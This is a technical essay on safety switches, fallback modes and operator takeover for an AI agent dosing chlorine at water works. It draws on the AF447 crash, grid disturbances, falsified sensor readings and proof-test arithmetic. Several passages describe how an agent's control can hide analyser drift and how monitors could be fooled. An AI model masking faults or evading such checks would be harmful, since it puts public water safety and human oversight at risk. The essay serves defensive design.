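Computer-security teams have a similar problem, since most of their alerts do not indicate a threat that needs action. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a language-model agent starts from one alert and searches a live monitoring system for evidence before it closes or escalates the alert. An agent at the water works could likewise fetch the dose trend, the last hand sample and the calibration date. It should add this evidence to the alarm but should not be able to close the alarm, because silencing a drift alarm can leave people with unprotected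 water.

Panigrahi (2026) argues in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* that operators who must approve every small deviation start approving by reflex. He recommends that agents carry out routine actions alone, pause for quick confirmation in moderately unusual cases and wait for a full review in risky ones. He also wants the people who run the process to set these thresholds, because suppliers and IT departments do not know the consequences of a missed alarm on a particular line. Panigrahi co-founded a company that sells software to manufacturers, and his article is opinion, but his advice to track how long people spend on escalated cases is easy to follow. Tracking would show, for example, whether operators are clearing drift alarms in five seconds, too quickly to have read them.

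### Handing over at the worst moment

Automation tends to hand over control when conditions exceed what it can handle, so the operator takes over at the hardest moment. The operator's understanding of the plant is also likely to be out of date after weeks of watching instead of controlling. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. The crash of Air France flight 447 shows that it can become fatal within minutes.

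On 1 June 2009, the airspeed readings on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

In its 2012 final report, the French air accident investigation authority, the BEA, found that the disconnection alerted the crew to a problem, but they did not know the reason for it. No message on the failure display explicitly mentioned unreliable airspeed. The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast. The pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time the display recovered,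 the aircraft had lost about 50 knots in the climb.

Another alert made the confusion worse by sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning. One of the pilots pressed a lit button that cancelled a different warning. The unlit button next to it would have silenced the alert.

The stall warning became misleading because it stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid and started again after the pilot lowered the nose and the speeds became valid. The correct action therefore appeared to bring the danger back. The drifting chlorine analyser has the same effect on a smaller scale, because restoring the right dose pushes the reading up to 1.14. The model alert includes an "expect" line for this reason.

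Guidance based on doubtful data can also mislead. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and then returned with a nose-up command. The BEA thought the pilot probably tried to follow the command, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends turning the flight director off. The water works should similarly hide the agent's dose proposals from the operator until hand samples have confirmed the analyser's readings.

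Blaming only the pilots would miss these design problems, and a French court has taken a similar view. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). The presiding judge said the lower court, which acquitted both companies in 2023, had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Both companies plan to appeal (dpa-AFX, *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash*, 2026).

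When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves at once, but at the works the fallback controller takes over first, and the operator has about an hour to find out what is wrong.

### Takeover time and lost skill

A plant can measure how well its operators take over control. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant while equipment or automatic controls failed. The participants were split into four groups of 23 with different support. The first group had an unfiltered alarm system, the second had only critical alarms, the third had critical alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI adviser. In the hardest scenario, alarms flooded the display, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating during the 18 minutes before a field operator could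 repair the cooling.

Amazu and colleagues timed the switch from automatic to manual separately from the correction that followed. The distinction matters because an operator can press the manual button in seconds without knowing what dose to set. They took both times from the simulator's logs, so the works could get similar figures from its own control system. For chlorine, the useful measures are the time from the alarm to the first hand test and the time until the dose is right.

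Operators on a real night shift would probably take longer than the participants in such experiments. Most of the participants were chemical engineering students who were expecting a test, while an operator may have gone months without seeing a fault.

Evidence on lost skill comes mainly from other professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after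 it. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

The pilot study is more relevant to chlorine dosing. Entering a dose by hand is easy, but an operator is likely to lose the skill of noticing that a normal-looking reading is wrong and working out the right dose from a hand test.

### Proving that people can run the plant

One proposal would require a plant to prove that its staff can run it without AI for a fixed period, such as 72 hours, under realistic stress. An instruction in a manual to "switch to manual control" would not be enough. Conventional controllers, safety systems and written procedures would stay in use. The plant would set a target for how quickly operators must stabilize the process, such as 30 minutes, and record the time they took, their errors and the share of staff who had taken part.

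The cost to the water works would be modest. Running without the agent for three days a year would lose about 0.8% of the agent's annual savings, and an hourly hand test that took 15 minutes would add 18 hours of work. The three days would cover nine eight-hour shifts, so each of the four crews would work at least two shifts without the agent.

There are several objections:

- A planned drill lacks surprise. The crew of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but without the many failure messages that appeared in the real event. Unannounced simulator exercises with confusing alarms would help.
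- A drill on a public water supply could itself cause harm. The works can reduce this risk by checking the analyser first and ending the drill if a hand test falls below 0.6 mg/L.
- Some plants are too fast or complex for manual control, and others can shut down safely. They should test their conventional fallback or their shutdown instead.
- The figure of 72 hours is arbitrary. If a new analyser takes two weeks to arrive, a three-day test is too short, while a plant that can restore its agent overnight may need less.

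The objections justify adapting the test to the plant, but not skipping it. If a plant has never run without its agent, nobody knows how long its staff would need to take control. It is better to find out while the analyser is accurate and a fallback is ready.

### If nobody answers

An alarm can go unanswered because the operator is ill, is busy with another emergency or has no phone signal. The works could respond in this order:

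1. At once, the fallback takes over and the alarm sounds in the control room and on the operator's phone.
2. After 10 minutes without an acknowledgement, the system calls the shift supervisor.
3. After 30 minutes without an acknowledgement, it calls an on-call engineer at another site.
4. After 60 minutes without a hand-test result, it raises the dose from 2.0 to 3.0 mg/L and keeps calling.

The last step depends on a test result because pressing a button does not protect the water. The drawbacks of the higher dose are acceptable for one night.

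If the water consumes more than 2.8 mg/L, even this dose is too low, and the switch has no safe automatic response left. A higher dose could approach the upper limit if consumption then fell, and closing the outlet would eventually leave the town without water. Somebody has to come and test the water, so the works should measure how long the on-call engineer takes to arrive when called at night without warning.

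## When many systems fall back at once, or someone falsifies the readings

A fallback that is safe at one water works can fail when many use it at once. Suppose 30 small works run the same agent and the same safety switch, share four technicians, and all enter the conservative mode in the same minute. If each visit takes 45 minutes including travel, the technicians can test the water at only four works in the first hour. Without a test result in time, the switches at the other 26 raise the chlorine dose from 2.0 to 3.0 mg/L. The technicians need six hours to visit all 30. One night at the higher dose does little harm, but if all 30 stayed at 3.0 mg/L, a shared chlorine stock that should last 15 days would run out in 10.

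An electricity grid has far less time to recover. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, investigated two events that show how a response that protects each unit can disturb the whole network. The equipment in both events followed simple fixed rules, and no AI agent was involved.

### The Blue Cut fire, August 2016

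On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The short circuit at 11:45 lasted about 42 milliseconds before the line's protection cleared it. The grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation, even though the short circuit had not cut off any solar plant.

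Solar plants use inverters to convert direct current into alternating current at the grid's frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America. A shortage of generation makes the frequency fall, and inverters disconnect if it falls too far. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, which caused one model of inverter to calculate a frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. About 700 MW of solar generation disconnected because of this error.

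The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, less than the 16.7 milliseconds of a single cycle at 60 Hz. Many manufacturers chose such a fast setting because a NERC standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, which they took as a requirement to disconnect. The investigators recommended a review of whether the standard should say clearly that it only permitted disconnection. Comparing the inverters with one another would not have exposed the error, because they were all wrong in the same way, like chlorine analysers that drift together.

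Inverters producing about another 450 MW paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. They stayed connected and returned to their earlier output over about two minutes. Inverters producing roughly 100 MW more started to pause and then tripped on excess current, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating. About two-thirds of the lost output was back within five minutes. Three plants kept 400 MW off until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had told them to cut production.

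NERC also reports simulations of a day with more solar power. In one, a single short circuit brought the voltage below 90% at about 7,200 MW of inverters. If all of them tripped, the frequency fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough for automatic equipment to start disconnecting customers. If they paused and then recovered by 10% of their output per second, the frequency stayed above that level. The investigators considered the mass trip highly unlikely, and a second simulation with different assumptions gave a milder 59.62 Hz after the loss of 5,563 MW. But the difference between tripping and pausing shows that how long units stay in fallback can matter as much as how many fall back.

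The inverter manufacturer and the California grid operator agreed on a delay of five seconds before a low-frequency trip and two seconds before a high-frequency trip. They also agreed to shorten the restart wait from about five minutes to 150 seconds. The investigators recommended that paused inverters return to full output within five seconds. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* records that NERC followed the report with an alert to the industry about inverter settings.

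The problem continued after these measures. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid, describes four more disturbances between March and June 2024. In the largest, 28 solar and wind units lost 1,046 MW. The line protection again worked properly in all four disturbances.

### The data centres of July 2024

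On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrestor short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern grid. Automatic equipment at each end repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, found that the data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup supply and that the utility had not disconnected any of them.

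A counting rule caused most of the loss. A data centre's protection typically moves the site to backup power if it counts three dips within one minute, and the site stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides. In this event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

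| Units | Trigger | Response | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, about 700 MW | Calculated frequency of 57 Hz or less | Trip within 10 milliseconds | Automatic, after about 5 minutes of normal readings |
| Solar, about 450 MW | Voltage below 90% of normal | Pause but stay connected | Automatic, over about 2 minutes |
| Data centres, about 1,260 MW | Typically three dips in one minute | Move to backup supply | By hand, hours later |

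The counting rule is sensible for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail. It caused trouble when combined with the line's repeated attempts to reconnect. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a site with a limit of five would not have tripped on the count. The dips came in pairs, so if the utility's equipment had left more than a minute between pairs, no site would have counted three in a minute. NERC therefore advises utilities to consider sensitive loads when they set the timing of reconnection attempts.

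Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing generation. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage rose to 107% of normal until operators switched off voltage-supporting equipment. Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC was concerned that operators had not expected the loss, since they have historically planned for losing large amounts of generation, not this much demand at once.

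### A larger repeat, and the rules since

Northern Virginia's data centres again took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid in February 2025, and far more on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which operates the grid there. In the July event, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to move to backup supply. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which triggered the fallback of a second group, totalling 1,099 MW. PJM's preliminary total was about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves and nearly 4% of the demand on its system. The operators needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within the permitted range.

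Until 2026, NERC mostly issued advice on data centres. After the 2024 event, it told grid operators and planners to require computer models of large loads, study how much demand a fault could remove, and agree on how fast those loads may reconnect. In January, NERC (2026) announced a further review, which describes cryptocurrency mines that also cut their demand during voltage dips.

In May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators, including testing new data centres before they begin operating, installing fault recorders, and working with customers to keep them connected through brief faults. Recipients had to report on their progress, but the alert did not require them to take the actions and carried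 no penalties.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October. According to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

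The first set of NERC standards will not specify which voltage and frequency disturbances a data centre must tolerate. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. Its own filing is meant to keep large computing sites connected until then (PJM, 2026). Texas's grid operator is already putting mandatory requirements into effect, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026).

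A size threshold also misses groups of smaller sites. Thirty 40 MW sites would each fall below the 50 MW limit, but together they draw 1,200 MW, almost as much as the third dip removed in 2024. If they follow the same rule, the grid could lose them all at once.

### How often 30 agents would trip together

In both grid events, a real disturbance reached many units at once. Spurious trips can also coincide. Suppose each of the 30 works has a probability of 0.0001 an hour of switching to the conservative mode when nothing is wrong. Each works would then have a spurious trip about every 14 months, and the group would have about 26 a year.

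If the trips are independent, two of the 30 works trip in the same hour about once in 26 years. The probability that all 30 trip in the same hour is 0.0001³⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰.

Now suppose that 5% of each works' trips have a cause that affects all 30:

- 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 shared trips an hour
- 0.000005 × 8,760 hours = 0.044 a year, or one in about 23 years

| Share of trips with a common cause | All 30 trip together |
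|---|---|
| 0% | practically never |
| 1% | once in 114 years |
| 5% | once in 23 years |
| 20% | once in 6 years |

With 300 works instead of 30, a shared trip would still happen about once in 23 years, but it would affect ten times as many towns. Experience is also a poor guide to the risk. Even at 5%, the company has a 65% chance of running all 30 works for ten years without a shared trip, and its records would then look as if the trips were independent.

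The 5% is an assumption. To replace it with a better figure, engineers have to look for things the works have in common. If all the works install the same faulty model update, their agents will make the same mistake. If they use the same type of analyser, all 30 could have the same software fault or reagent from the same bad batch. The works may also depend on one data feed or computing service. Under the switching rule described earlier, a works enters the conservative mode when its agent has sent nothing for 15 minutes. If all 30 agents run on one remote service, an outage of that length would switch every works to that mode in the same minute.

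### Remedies and their costs

**Ride-through** means staying in normal operation during a disturbance that will soon pass. Examples are the water works' four-minute wait in the suspect state and the solar inverters' five-second delay. The drawback is a slower response, and at the works each extra minute raises the switching point by 0.01 mg/L.

Ride-through can also require new equipment. One manufacturer told NERC's investigators that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Data-centre developers have made a similar objection. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* quotes their trade group, which wants NERC to consider what the equipment can tolerate and not to single out one industry. After the July 2026 event, the chair of PJM's operating committee in effect answered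 that argument by saying that the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Tests on installed equipment could settle much of this dispute by showing how much of the sensitivity comes from the hardware and how much from adjustable settings.

**Staggered thresholds** spread the trips out. When an agent goes silent, the 30 works could wait between 15 and 44 minutes before tripping, each one minute longer than the last. A 30-minute outage would then trip about half of them. The works with the longest wait would keep its last dose for 44 minutes, which is acceptable as long as its analyser is working and the switch still checks the tolerance band.

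Staggering thresholds helps only if the disturbance crosses them gradually. In July 2024, spreading the sites' voltage thresholds between 70% and 90% of normal would have made no difference, because every dip fell straight below 70%. Different limits on the number of dips would have kept some sites connected. At the water works, the low-chlorine thresholds can vary only slightly, because the switching point of 0.77 mg/L is so close to the edge of the band at 0.8 mg/L.

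**Staggered returns** prevent a second shock when the units come back. If the 1,260 MW of data centres had reconnected at 50 MW a minute, the return would have taken 25 minutes. Solar plants need to return quickly after a fault, because the grid is short of power until they do. If a faulty update tripped the 30 agents, a staggered return also limits the risk, because the first agent to return will probably trip again while the other 29 works are still safely in fallback. The drawback is that the last works may wait weeks for its agent.

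**A cap on the capacity in fallback** limits the loss to what the network can absorb. Grid operators already hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss they expect, so a natural rule is that no shared cause should be able to remove more than that. The cap is much harder to enforce during an event. If ten water treatment works are allowed in fallback and the analyser at an eleventh turns out to be wrong, keeping that plant's agent in charge would put the town's water at risk.

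The company should therefore apply the cap in advance by limiting how many works a single cause can affect. It could install each update at five works a week, so that a bad version trips five works instead of 30. A good update would then take six weeks to reach everyone, which is a drawback if it fixes a security flaw. Using two types of analyser would limit the damage from a bad batch of reagent, but the company would have to stock more spare parts and train its technicians on both.

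**Notifying the network operator** costs the least, but many sites have not done it. SAN reports that NERC examined 33,282 MW of working data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. The operator needs to know in advance what triggers each site's fallback, how much demand or supply the fallback removes, and how that demand or supply returns. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) points out that these changes happen within seconds and leave almost no time to respond, so a message during the event comes too late. The 30 works should give similar notice to whoever manages the technicians and the chlorine stock.

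### Deliberately false readings

Sensor errors are usually accidental, but someone could also falsify a reading. A false alarming value can force an unnecessary fallback, and a false normal value can prevent a necessary one. Preventing a fallback is worse at a single waterworks, because it can leave people with unprotected water, but an unnecessary fallback could be more dangerous across a whole power grid if it removes thousands of megawatts.

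A cautious rule does not remove this problem. If the switch acts when either of two analysers gives an alarming value, one analyser with false readings can force a fallback. Requiring both to agree removes that risk but lets one such analyser prevent a fallback. With the two-out-of-three voting described earlier, a single analyser with false readings can neither force nor prevent a fallback.

| Rule for falling back | One false sensor can force it | One false sensor can prevent it |
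|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | yes | no |
| Both of two sensors | no | yes |
| Any two of three sensors | no | no |

The last row holds only if the sensors are separate all the way to the switch. Three analysers that send their readings through one gateway count as one sensor here, because anyone who controlled the gateway could change all three readings. At least one analyser should therefore have its own cable to the PLC. The switch's thresholds and the record of hand samples should also be on a network that neither the agent nor the company's office computers can write to. The plant can still send data out through a link that physically carries traffic only one way. This separation makes maintenance slower and more expensive, since an engineer has to visit the plant to change a threshold.

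Physical plausibility checks compare a reading with what the plant could do. The chlorine level cannot exceed the dose, so a reading of 2.5 mg/L at a steady dose of 2.0 must be wrong. The level also cannot change faster than the water mixes. In the two-hour tank, losing the entire dose lowers the level by about 0.017 mg/L in the first minute, so a reading that falls from 1.0 to 0.7 in a minute is dropping 18 times too fast. A similar check on the solar inverters would have rejected a fall from 60 to 57 Hz within one cycle.

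When a reading fails such a test, the works should treat it as untrusted and enter the conservative mode. However, a fallback that could harm a network needs confirmation from a second source first. Plausibility checks cannot catch a false value that fits the physics, such as a steady 1.0 mg/L. Hand samples remain the best defence against such values, since a test kit has no network connection.

If all 30 works report low chlorine in the same minute, the person on duty should suspect the shared data path before the water, because 30 rivers seldom change together. Phoning a works where somebody can test the water by hand would help to tell which is at fault. If the hand test shows 1.0 mg/L while the control room's screen shows 0.6, the search for the fault can start with whatever the 30 works have in common.

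## Testing the switch, and what standards and law ask for

A safety switch may sit idle for a year, so a works can't rely on daily operation to show that it still functions. The works has to test the switch before giving the agent control of the dose, and at intervals afterwards.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it at the water works |
|---|---|
| Missed trips | Share of real faults in which the true level left the recoverable region before the switch acted |
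| Spurious trips | Switches to the conservative mode per year when nothing was wrong |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault to the switch |
| Time to a stable state | Time from the switch until the true level is between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L and stays there |
| Harm avoided | Hours below the hard limit without the switch, minus hours below it with the switch |

A report should give both missed and spurious trips, because a switch that never leaves the conservative mode misses nothing. It should also give the true chlorine level alongside the detection delay. The CUSUM takes 28 days to detect a drift of 0.002 mg/L a day, but the true level is still 0.94 mg/L by then, whereas a delay of half an hour matters when a pump is failing.

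The time to reach a stable state depends mostly on the plant. If the fallback restores the dose to 2.0 mg/L on day 30 of the original drift, the level in the two-hour tank takes about 2.2 hours to climb from 0.4 to 0.8 mg/L.

Harm avoided can be negative, meaning the switch made the outcome worse. Suppose the switch trips even though the analyser is accurate, during a storm in which the water consumes 2.0 mg/L of chlorine. The agent would have raised the dose and kept the chlorine level at 1.0 mg/L, but the fallback's fixed dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves no chlorine in the water.

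A plant also needs to run enough tests. If a switch passes ten fault tests out of ten, its true rate of missed trips could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To show a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the switch has to pass about 300 tests without a miss, and only a simulation can supply that many.

### Replaying records and injecting faults

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers feed old plant records to the switch and note when it would have acted. This gives a first estimate of how often the switch would trip spuriously, but a year of records is too short for a reliable one. The CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 15 months on average, so about 46% of one-year records would contain none.

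Replay is much weaker at revealing missed trips, because the recorded readings do not respond to the switch or the agent. Suppose the records date from before the works installed the agent, when the dose was constant. The tolerance band would catch a drifting analyser in those records, so a works that relied on replay would conclude that the band was good enough. But the band misses the same drift once the agent controls the dose.

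The next test therefore needs a simulation in which the agent's doses change the water, which in turn changes the readings. Engineers inject one fault at a time, then combinations, and compare the switch's response with the correct response. The table uses the switching rule and weekly hand samples described earlier.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Analyser drifts up by 0.02 mg/L a day | Conservative mode on day 7, when the hand sample fails |
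| Drift and consumption both rise by 0.02 mg/L a day, so neither reading nor dose changes | The same |
| Reading freezes at 1.0 while the analyser's counter keeps advancing | Conservative mode after 20 minutes |
| Pump output falls, lowering the level by 0.01 mg/L a minute | Conservative mode within 5 minutes of the reading passing 0.8 |
| River becomes cleaner and consumption falls by 0.3 mg/L | Suspect state, a passed hand sample, then normal operation |

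The last row tests for spurious trips, because the agent is right to cut the dose in that case. The test in the second row is worth repeating without the hand sample, to check that the switch acts once the sample is overdue.

Zheng and colleagues propose an architecture in which testing also supplies the failure modes and calibrates the thresholds for the monitor that later checks the running system. Engineers who tune thresholds on one set of simulated faults should test them on a different set, or the results will overstate how well the switch works.

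### A stress test in a simulated building

The effect of a sensor error depends on how the controller responds to it and how the process responds to the controller's decisions. Saad Saoud measured these effects separately in an August 2026 simulation of 20 building zones. Each run covered 30 days in 15-minute steps, for a total of 57,600 decisions. A controller increased the ventilation in a zone whenever carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm). An ideal controller followed the same rule using the true concentration instead of the sensor's reading.

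Each controller ran with the same occupants, weather and random noise, so any difference between two runs came from the controllers' decisions. The water works could use this method by running every injected fault twice, with and without the switch, on the same simulated river.

| Controller and drift | Steps that differ from the ideal controller | Loss of comfort (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
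| Raw readings, normal drift | 2.59% | 0.001 |
| Raw readings, eight times normal drift | 7.00% | 0.08 |
| Median filter, normal drift | 6.31% | 0.11 |
| Median filter, eight times normal drift | 8.63% | 0.18 |

With normal drift, carbon dioxide exceeded 1,000 ppm about 41.3% of the time under both the raw-reading controller and the ideal one, compared with 48.2% without any control. Even at eight times normal drift, energy use differed by only about 0.3%.

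Saad Saoud gives several reasons for the small effect. Unnecessary and missed boosts were about equally common and partly cancelled each other out. The air responded slowly, so one wrong step had little time to affect it. Many of the disagreements probably also occurred close to the threshold, where the two choices were nearly equally good.

The median filter, meant to remove single spikes, made the controller react late whenever the concentration crossed the threshold. It used the median of the last three valid readings, which spanned about half an hour because readings were 15 minutes apart. Two other safeguards, rejecting implausible jumps and falling back on occupancy when data were missing, hardly changed the result. At the water works, where readings are a minute apart, the same filter would add a delay of about a minute, equivalent to a change of 0.01 mg/L when the pump is failing.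 Because the delay depends on the sampling interval, the filter needs testing at the interval the plant will use.

Saad Saoud also tested three sensor-driven controllers under 16 mixtures of drift and missing data, 48 combinations in all. He had decided beforehand what would count as a material difference from the ideal controller:

- different decisions in at least 10% of steps
- a change of at least two percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm
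- a loss of at least one comfort point

None of the 48 crossed any of these thresholds. The grid stopped at four times normal drift, so it excluded the runs at eight times.

These results are reassuring about ventilation in this simulation but provide little evidence about chlorine. Saad Saoud did not calibrate the model to a real building, the process tolerates errors well, and the drift moved randomly up and down instead of growing in one direction. If a chlorine analyser drifted by a random step of typically 0.02 mg/L each day, its error after 30 days would typically be about 0.11 mg/L, compared with 0.6 mg/L for the steady drift. Saad Saoud expects a persistent bias to do more damage and recommends testing it next.

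Counting disagreements could even hide the chlorine problem, because each day the agent cuts the dose by 0.02 mg/L when it should make no change, and each cut looks almost right.

### Hardware, shadow operation and live tests

CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real PLC runs the switch while a computer simulates the plant and sends the PLC the signals an analyser would send. Engineers can then cut the power during conservative mode to see whether the latch survives, stop the gateway, or hang the program to see whether the watchdog responds.

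The standby pump needs its own timed test. If the changeover takes 12 minutes instead of the assumed 5, the switching point rises from 0.77 to 0.84 mg/L and the band at 0.8 mg/L is too late.

Next, the switch runs alongside the live plant, where it receives live data and records when it would have acted, but changes nothing. Staff take a manual sample after each recorded trip to check whether it was spurious. Three months without a spurious trip are still consistent with a true rate of 12 a year, and showing that the rate is below one a year takes three years without one. Thirty plants running the same switch for six weeks would together collect more than three years of experience, though a shared fault such as a bad software update might not occur in those six weeks.

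This stage does not test for hidden drift if the fallback controls the dose throughout, because drift then appears in the reading, as it does in old records. The works can observe hidden drift only once the agent has some control over the dose, which is a reason to begin with narrow limits and daily hand samples.

After that come periodic live tests, which engineers call proof tests. A test at the works could go like this:

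1. A technician checks the analyser against a hand sample and confirms that the standby pump has chlorine.
2. The technician adds 0.15 mg/L to the analyser's signal. The reading rises from 1.00 to 1.15, still inside the band, so the band should not react.
3. The technician enters the hand sample of 1.00. The difference exceeds 0.13, and the switch should enter the conservative mode.
4. Staff record when the fallback takes over, when the alarm arrives and when the operator finishes the hand test.
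5. The technician removes the offset. The reading returns to 1.00, and the latch should still hold.

Pressing the button for the conservative mode would be quicker, but it would not test the analyser or the comparison. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that periodic tests do not always reveal every hidden fault. Staff cannot test some parts without destroying them, stopping the process or exposing themselves to danger, and some test methods miss certain faults.

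Under the staged return described earlier, each test would also keep the agent from full authority for three weeks, about 6% of a year. The works could reasonably shorten the stages after a planned test, because the cause of the trip is known, provided the analyser passes its check against hand samples.

### The probability of failure on demand

A proof test finds faults that have been waiting unnoticed, such as a seized standby pump. The longer the gap between tests, the more likely it is that one is waiting when a real fault occurs. Engineers express this as the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protective function fails when the plant needs it. The simplified formula in HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* is

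average PFD = failure rate × test interval / 2

The failure rate counts only dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test. Just after a test, the probability that such a failure is present is close to zero. It grows almost in proportion to time and reaches about failure rate × test interval just before the next test, so the average is half of that.

Suppose the switch, its wiring and the standby pump together have 0.000002 such failures an hour, or one in about 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give

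0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

and two-yearly tests give 0.0175. The two values fall in different safety integrity levels (SILs), the grades that the standards use for protective functions. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, list the bands. SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.01 to 0.1, SIL 2 from 0.001 to 0.01, and SIL 3 from 0.0001 to 0.001.

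| Test interval | Average PFD | Falls in the band for |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0007 | SIL 3 |
| One year | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| Two years | 0.0175 | SIL 1 |

Skipping one yearly test is therefore enough to lose a level. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires plants to use this kind of calculation to set how often they run proof tests.

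A higher level requires more than frequent testing. For SIL 3, the process standard also requires hardware that keeps working after one fault. In practice this means duplicating parts, so a single pump would not qualify even with monthly tests.

Testing only the convenient parts also doesn't help much. In HSE's example, a valve's four kinds of failure total 0.016 a year, and a full test is possible only every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months catches just over half of the failures and cuts the PFD to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would still leave 0.014, because only the full test can find the remaining failures. Similarly, testing the PLC's logic every month and the pump every two years at the water works could leave a pump fault undetected for up to two years.

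The formula also applies only to functions that a plant needs at most once a year and no more than twice per test interval. With yearly tests and five real faults a year, it gives 5 × 0.0088 = 0.044 missed trips a year. That is too high if staff repair each failure after the first missed trip, because the equipment fails only 0.0175 times a year and there cannot be more missed trips than failures. For frequent demands, the failure rate per hour is the better measure. Lundteigen and colleagues also suggest giving some credit for successful responses to real demands, since each one tests much of the same equipment.

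Once the fallback is running, the operator has to test the water. HSE's *Control systems*, an older technical guide, gives the typical probability that a person fails to take the correct action as 0.1, or 0.01 with exceptional care in design and training. The operator is therefore likely to be about ten times less reliable than the hardware, and better alarms and drills may improve reliability more than a second test of the pump each year.

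### Faults that the formula leaves out

The formula describes random hardware failures that have occurred since the last test. A software fault has no meaningful rate per hour. If the switch compares the wrong two numbers, it has done so since installation, and the fault stays harmless until the right conditions arise. A monthly test that never creates those conditions will pass every month. Engineers call these faults systematic failures, and HSE's guide recommends different defences against them, including careful specification, control of changes and dissimilar technology.

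Drift that nobody planned for is a failure of this kind. Suppose one real fault in ten is drift that the agent hides, and the switch has no test for it. The overall probability of a missed trip is then

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0088) = 0.108

or about 12 times what the hardware calculation gives. Testing the hardware monthly instead of yearly would lower it only to 0.101. Adding the comparison with hand samples would do far more.

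The "one in ten" is an assumption, and no table of drift rates for learning agents exists to replace it. A plant can quote 0.0088 for its hardware, but should not present it as the probability that the whole arrangement fails.

### Separating control from protection

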